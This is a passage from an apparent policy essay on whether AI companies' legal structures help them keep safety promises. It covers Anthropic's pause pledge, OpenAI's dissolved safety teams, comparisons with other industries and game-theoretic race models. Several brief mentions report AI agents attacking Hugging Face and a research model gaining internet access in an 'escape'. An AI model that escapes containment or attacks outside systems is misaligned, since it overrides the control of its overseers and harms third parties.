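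Corporate structure explains little of the difference in scores. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body: OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Inflection, another public benefit corporation, was one of eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights.

The study measures how well companies document their compliance, which may differ from how well they comply. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero on protecting its model weights may still have protected them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count, and that companies report after six months on what they did, including whether they changed anything because of the promise.

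At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, one of the signatories, had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one. Neither company is mission-led in the sense used here, which fits the hopeful view that a company's structure helps it keep its promises. The record on the second promise fits that view less well, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

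The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available by 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Form | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
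| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

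The two mission-led companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, come first. This is partly circular, because the governance grade rewards a company for having a structure that puts safety above profit. But the order stays the same without that grade. The other five letter grades average 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI and 2.00 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small with or without the governance grade.

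The index is open to other objections. The experts relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, which the institute could not check. Each expert could also choose how to weight the indicators. The institute itself campaigns for stricter AI rules. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

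The main problem with using the index to judge promises, though, is that it grades current practice. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it still came first in July, although the reviewers sharply criticised the change. A company that makes no promises can get an F without breaking any. We have to track specific promises to find out which companies keep them.

### Promises that lapsed without an announcement

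In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research.

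This looks like an unusually clear case of a broken promise because the promise included a number, although OpenAI has never published the figures that would settle whether it was kept. The nonprofit had full legal control of the company throughout, so control by a mission-led board did not guarantee that the company would provide the computing power for one of its best-known safety promises.

*OpenAI Report Card* lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI dissolved Preparedness shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. These closures are weaker evidence, because a company can move safety staff to other teams without doing less safety work, and nobody has shown that the Preparedness team would have prevented the attack.

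xAI, which Musk had set up as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, gave up its mission form altogether. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. It had made no announcement, and at the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. xAI had not promised to keep the status for ever, and it gave no public reason for the change. Critics saw hypocrisy. It also signed the Seoul commitments, published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

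Between the last two editions of the *AI Safety Index*, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A company that is losing interest in its mission will probably drop its public-benefit legal form, as xAI did, and neglect safety for the same reason, so xAI's decline does not show that keeping the form would have helped. It does show that the form gave little protection once the owner no longer wanted it.

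### Google's weapons pledge

Google changed its promise openly. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the decision by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google's 2004 prospectus also prominently featured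 a commitment that was not legally binding, the motto "Don't Be Evil", which critics accuse the company of abandoning.

Google DeepMind is also the nearest example we have of a company with a public mission but no legal structure to protect it. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders spent years asking for a separate legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Four years later Hassabis, one of the founders, defended the removal of the weapons pledge. He may have changed his mind about military work, but a separate DeepMind could have made its own decision about the pledge.

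According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications, and all reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Two of the four had corporate structures meant to protect their mission. The change in American politics and the size of defence budgets seem to explain the reversals better than corporate law does.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back

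Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" regardless of what its rivals did (original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

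The early revisions were modest. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May, the month it first applied its next security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but a sceptic would say that the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

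Version 3.0, a complete rewrite released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The federal government had not acted on safety either. Some of the safeguards for future models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining those safeguards weakly, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

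Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in separate columns what the company plans to do whatever happens and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second column on its own, though it makes some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are doing the same. It argues that if a careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

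This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, because a promise to pause alone matters only if others might continue. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. In a discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company could not back out of the policy. We have only his account, but if it is accurate, some staff were making a firmer promise than the written policy, which Anthropic had always described as open to revision.

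Anthropic revised this promise rather than breaking it, because it announced the change, gave its reasons and kept the old versions on its website.

The revision soon mattered. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused largely by AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. The current policy then calls for measures such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats, but not for a pause.

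The case also supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

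### Promises and pauses that cost something

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. Many of the promises that companies have kept would not pass that test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding more weaknesses in its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but it chose the goal, judged the result and gave up little to achieve it.

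Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon is the best example of a company keeping a costly promise, but the promise was narrow. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists pressed Amodei about an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the armed forces had used Anthropic's system, but said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

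OpenAI has twice paused some of its work without having promised to. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses came after the Hugging Face attack, when another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too.

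Anthropic also held back in late November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In February it had dropped its promise to hold back, but the pause supports its claim, added to the policy in April, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. However, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore cannot rely on the pause as it could on a binding commitment.

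### Whether structure predicts behaviour

The two mission-led companies took the top two places out of nine in the *AI Safety Index*. Nine companies form 36 possible pairs, so this would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. A much more likely one is that founders who worry about AI choose unusual legal structures and also hire safety researchers. Anthropic might have scored just as well with the same founders and an ordinary legal structure.

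A company's structure has predicted very little about whether it keeps a promise to pause. Mission-led and ordinary companies both weakened these pledges and gave similar reasons. Structure may still affect smaller decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as how long a company tests a model.

Researchers could get better evidence by first listing every safety promise by every large developer, with its date and exact wording, so that nobody could pick only the famous failures. For each promise that came due, they would record what the company would have had to give up to keep it and what the company did. They would also need to know how often safety staff asked for a delay, how long a delay they got, and how much revenue the company expected to lose by waiting.

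Companies hold nearly all of this information. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a yearly report on its public benefit, but the company itself defines success. Outside reviewers can do better, and since April Anthropic's trust has had the power to approve who is selected. But one reviewer, METR, could not publish some of what it saw because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material. Governments can demand more. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 to hand over documents on their safety incidents and safeguards.

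The most informative comparison would be between companies that face the same problem at about the same time. If evaluators found a similar flaw in new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they could record how long each company delayed its release and who made the decision. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of whether legal structure affects safety decisions than the companies' mission statements are.

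## What earlier attempts in other industries show

Comparisons of that kind would take years to collect, and the oldest mission-led AI developer, OpenAI, is only eleven years old. Other industries have longer records. Danish foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century, and companies and governments have tried to join their rivals in giving up something profitable.

### Foundations that own companies

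The founder of a successful Danish company sometimes gives it irrevocably to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main purpose is to preserve the company. The foundation has no owners who could demand dividends or sell their stake, and its charter usually requires it to keep control of the company. The brewer Carlsberg, the German engineering firm Bosch and India's Tata Group all have such owners, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. The drug company Novo Nordisk has a formal structure close to OpenAI's. Its foundation holds about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes, while the OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI's shares and chooses the company's directors.

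In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. They estimated that 30 per cent of foundation-owned firms survive beyond the age of 40 without closing or being absorbed by another company, against 10 per cent of the rest. Foundation-owned firms also borrowed less, with shareholders' own money financing 52 per cent of their assets on average, compared with 42 per cent at the other firms.

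The survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders typically hand over their companies about 30 years after starting them, and companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only firms that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. This corrects for early failures, but founders still have little reason to set up a foundation for a company they expect to collapse. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders choose this structure for companies that already suit it. They also found no significant difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in how often they closed or merged, so much of the benefit may come from having a patient owner of any kind.

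A company can also survive for a long time without doing especially well. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States and concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable if the foundation is well run. Danish foundation-owned companies tend to be about as profitable as others but grow more slowly and take less risk.

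Slow growth would be a serious problem for an AI developer, even if lower risk sounds attractive. Foundations dislike selling shares because it dilutes their control, so their companies have to fund most of their growth from profits. Thomsen and colleagues doubt that foundation ownership suits a company that cannot finance much of its expansion from profits. Anthropic is such a company, with an operating loss and roughly $900 billion of commitments.

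The foundations also differ in purpose from OpenAI's nonprofit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to pay for medical research and other good causes. It can fund more of these causes when the company earns more. The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate maker and supports a school, is in the same position. OpenAI's nonprofit also gains when its company prospers, but its legal purpose may require it to stop a profitable product.

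Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can use its power quickly. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in weight-loss drugs, its chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave because they could not agree with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about the board's future membership. The foundation's own chairman took over. OpenAI's nonprofit board, by contrast, could not make its dismissal of the chief executive last in 2023. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a more competitive company, so investors had little reason to resist. Its record is therefore weak evidence that a foundation would use its control to give up a large profit, though it is good evidence that a foundation can keep control for decades.

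### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that raised money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians sacrifice profit for a mission sharply at odds with it. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

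The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced, at the board's insistence, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made its ice cream in Israel. The board objected to sales in the occupied West Bank. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the board could not end those sales without leaving Israel altogether. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around this time, though it had also just published disappointing results.

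In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had hurt their owner and got the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

The board's position has since become much worse. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited the board's directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger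 agreement gave them no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new rules on who can serve.

Days later the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly. A spokeswoman replied that the appointments follow the merger agreement.

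Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can do too much as well as too little, and they expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. Three companies are also very few to generalise from, and investors' losses are an odd measure of failure for guardians whose job may be to impose those losses.

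The same events support nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have failed because they had too little power to carry out their decisions. They could announce a policy, but Unilever appointed the managers, controlled the money and found a way to continue the sales. A new owner then rewrote the rules for the board, and the directors had little standing to object in court. OpenAI's Foundation has more control, since it appoints the company's directors, and more legal protection, since two attorneys general can go to court to defend its purpose. Anthropic's trust can replace a majority of the company's directors, but the Ben & Jerry's case is a reason to ask who could enforce the trust's rights if someone tried to take them away.

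The vagueness of the company's mission made the dispute worse. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission covered matters such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the Israeli licence had nothing to do with it, but the board disagreed. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is much broader than anything in the Unilever agreement, so future trustees could have even more room to disagree about what it requires.

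Even excellent guardians would have limited effect if only one or two AI companies had them, because other companies would take up the profitable projects the guardians rejected. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither company adopted a guardian structure. Rivals have to act together to avoid this problem.

### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

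Banks worried that if they refused to lend to an oil company because of climate change, they might lose the business to another bank. In April 2021, 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations. The Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* explains that members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees. Each bank set its own interim targets, faced no fine for missing them, and could leave whenever it liked.

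The alliance grew quickly, and at its peak it had nearly 150 members holding more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The six largest American banks then left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer. The remaining members had meanwhile loosened the 1.5-degree requirement, but this did not stop the departures. In October 2025 they voted to close the alliance and leave its guidance available for any bank to use.

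Republican politicians had argued for several years that climate alliances broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. They said that banks that jointly cut off finance for coal and oil act like a cartel, because less finance means less production and higher prices. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states brought a related case against three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states accused them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output, which is the usual competition concern about universal owners. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed.

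No court ever ruled that the banking alliance was illegal, but Singapore Law Watch reports that fear of antitrust suits was already driving banks out in late 2024. A long lawsuit can be expensive even for a bank that wins. Politics seems to have mattered at least as much as the fear of lawsuits. The antitrust statutes had not changed since 2021, but Donald Trump had just won an election on a promise to produce more oil and gas. A bank that already wanted to leave could also cite the legal risk as a respectable reason.

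The asset managers' sister group followed a similar course. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the group suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left, and announced in October that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050.

The alliance probably did not change lending much while it existed. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examined bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks with climate commitments reduced their lending to the high-emission sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments did much the same. The estimates rule out an extra cut of more than about 3 per cent by the banks with commitments. Borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had done so.

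*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2022) had found a larger effect. In its sample of large loans around the world, mostly from before the alliance, high-emission companies received less credit after their banks made climate commitments, but they did not clearly become greener. The two studies cover different loans and commitments, so both may be right. The European study bears more directly on the alliance, and it suggests that joining was easy because members had to do little beyond what other banks were already doing.

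If so, the banks also gave up little by leaving. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo dropped its climate targets but the other five large American banks kept theirs. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, considers those targets too weak and says the banks have continued to finance new fossil-fuel projects. AI developers' voluntary promises have some of the same weaknesses, because the developers mostly set their own limits and can loosen them.

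### How DuPont came to support a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of companies and governments together giving up a profitable product, a group of chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

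DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the theory and opposed regulation, but promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes for a few years but cut back this research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

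By 1986 British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and a lawsuit by an environmental group had put the US Environmental Protection Agency on a timetable for deciding whether to regulate further. If the United States acted alone, DuPont would face limits that its European competitors escaped, as had happened with spray cans. An international limit would bind them all and create a market for substitutes, in which a company with DuPont's laboratories could expect to do well. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so limits did not threaten the company's survival.

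The treaty followed a year later and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. Three senators reminded its chairman of the 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify a ban. On 15 March a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

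Profit explains DuPont's support for a treaty fairly well, but it doesn't explain the timing of this last step. DuPont's substitutes were no closer to the market on 24 March than on 4 March, but the evidence was much stronger. So DuPont did keep its promise, thirteen years after making it. By then, a treaty already required both DuPont and its competitors to make large cuts.

### Why the treaty worked

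Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol agreed not to buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later stopped selling CFCs to them or buying products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could therefore gain little by staying out and supplying everyone else. Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after the fund had been agreed. Members could also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 industrial countries had agreed to end CFC production by 1996.

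Substitutes appeared faster than many companies had predicted. Once regulation gave them a reason to look, some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or skip the cleaning altogether, and saved money. But some of the new refrigerants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

The treaty's benefits were also unusually large relative to its cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. The US government therefore had good reason to act whatever other countries did, which made its threat to regulate believable.

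Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped making about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring stations could detect the emissions from far away because the gas stays in the air for decades.

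### Which case frontier AI resembles

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Frontier AI is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few large producers | Nearly 150 banks, with many more outside | The success, for now |
| Cost of complying | About 2% of DuPont's revenue at stake | Low at first, then rising political and legal costs | The failure |
| Verification | Production records and measurements of the air | Banks' own targets and estimates | A mixture |
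| Substitute | Other chemicals that did the same job | Cleaner loans, but often not for the same borrower | The failure on speed, the success on some safeguards |
| Legal backing | A treaty with trade penalties | None, and a threat of lawsuits | The failure, so far |

The small number of frontier developers is the most encouraging similarity to the ozone case. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of people could negotiate for most of the leading developers. This advantage may not last, because a new AI developer can start from a model whose weights another company has published, whereas a new CFC producer needed a chemical plant.

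The comparison with DuPont is much weaker on cost, because a safety rule could take a far larger share of an AI company's revenue. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so a rule that cut their sales by a tenth would have cost it about 0.2 per cent. The same cut would cost a company that sells only AI 10 per cent, and that company might have borrowed heavily because it expected to grow. Google and Amazon have other businesses, so a rule would threaten them less than it would OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments also lack an estimate for AI as persuasive as the one for ozone. A government that expected a catastrophe might gain by slowing its own developers even if other countries continued, but one that mainly feared losing a military lead would want the others to slow down first.

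Some AI activity is fairly easy to check. Large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, and their owners keep records of who rents them. But a more efficient training method can't be detected in the air, as CFCs can, and a safe model and a dangerous one can use the same chips. An agreement on computing power could therefore be checked somewhat like CFC production, but one to train models carefully would depend on the developers' own reports, as the banks' targets did, unless outsiders such as embedded evaluators could see the work.

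Whether a substitute is available depends on what the agreement covers. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold. AI customers want capable systems, and capability is a source of the danger, so nothing can easily replace a more powerful model that a developer holds back. But a model with better protection against theft or misuse can do nearly the same work for customers as one without it. Developers should therefore find it easier to agree on safeguards than on a slower pace.

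Legal backing is the condition that governments can change most directly. Some American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, but no treaty limits frontier AI or penalises countries that don't join. Developers who make agreements among themselves also have to consider antitrust law, as the banks did. DuPont's reversal suggests that a credible threat of law can change what companies want, because a company with a good substitute gains when its rivals have to use one too. Anthropic may have a similar interest in the federal minimum standard that Amodei supports. That is a reason for legislators to check whether the details favour Anthropic, but a rule can benefit the public even if a company profits from it, as the ozone layer's recovery shows in DuPont's case.

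## Can rival AI companies slow down together?

Even a handful of developers who would all prefer a slower race may fail to slow down. Suppose two developers each choose to race or to pace. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The table shows what each developer earns and how much harm the rest of the world suffers, in arbitrary units.

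| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A earns 8, B earns 8, harm 0 | A earns 2, B earns 10, harm 6 |
| A races | A earns 10, B earns 2, harm 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4, harm 12 |

A developer that cares only about its own earnings will race. If its rival slows down, racing earns it 10 instead of 8, and if its rival races, racing earns it 4 instead of 2. Two such developers will therefore both race and earn 4 each, although they would earn 8 each if both slowed down.

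Now suppose that each developer also cares about the harm, and subtracts *w* times the harm from its earnings. If its rival paces, pacing is worth 8 to it and racing is worth 10 − 6*w*. If its rival races, pacing is worth 2 − 6*w* and racing is worth 4 − 12*w*. Either way, racing adds 2 to its earnings and 6 to the harm, so pacing is better once *w* exceeds 1/3. When *w* is exactly 1/3, the developer minds a loss of 3 to the world as much as a loss of 1 to itself.

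If only one developer cares that much, it slows down alone. Harm falls from 12 to 6, but the careful developer earns 2, the worst result in the table, while its rival earns 10. The careful developer's investors may then look for new managers.

Two developers that care enough can stop racing without any agreement. A fine could stop selfish developers too. Both would welcome a fine of more than 2 for racing, because each would then pace and earn 8 instead of 4. Liability could have the same effect. If courts made each developer pay for more than a third of the harm it added, even a selfish one would pace.

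Selfish developers could also keep an agreement if each could check on the other. Suppose they agree to pace for a year, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other racing. If the figures in the table are monthly earnings, a developer that cheats from the start and hides it for eight months earns 8 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 96, the same as it would have earned by pacing all year. Cheating therefore earns more only if it stays hidden for longer than eight months. A shorter period would be enough if an early lead made later progress faster, as it might when AI systems help to build their successors.

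The example assumes that developers agree on how much harm racing causes. A developer that thinks it is unusually careful may believe that its racing would add only 2 to the harm, and it would pace only if *w* exceeded 1. If two developers each believed this about themselves and had a *w* of 0.9, both would race and cause the full harm of 12. Real companies also choose among many speeds, have more than one rival, and may lose their influence over safety if they fall behind.

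### A race that only one team can win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more extreme race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

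Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival would be able and willing to overtake it by taking more risk. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader has no reason to choose less than full safety.

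Extra teams make the race more dangerous. Suppose skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

Information about skill also makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in that example learn both skill levels before they choose, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because teams that know they are close in skill take much greater risks. This gives outside evaluators a reason to be careful about what they publish. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept a promised waiting period without revealing how good its unreleased models were.

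The model assumes that only one company wins and that the companies make no agreements with each other. This fits the feared scenario of one company suddenly gaining a runaway lead better than it fits the current market, where several companies sell comparable AI systems.

### From a staff letter to a three-step plan

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. The antitrust scholar Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would pause too. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

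Employees took up the idea in their July statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, somewhat fewer than IFP counted. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

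They asked for government support to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) suggests that the political setting may explain the cautious wording. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models under few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Companies could reasonably fear that a government with more power to slow them would use it unevenly.

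One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A developer that wants to slow down but believes its rivals do not may race in self-defence, so it helps to know that senior people at the rivals are worried too. But this knowledge does not stop a selfish developer from taking the 10 in the example. Employees could stop such a developer only by giving it more to lose from racing, for instance by threatening to leave.

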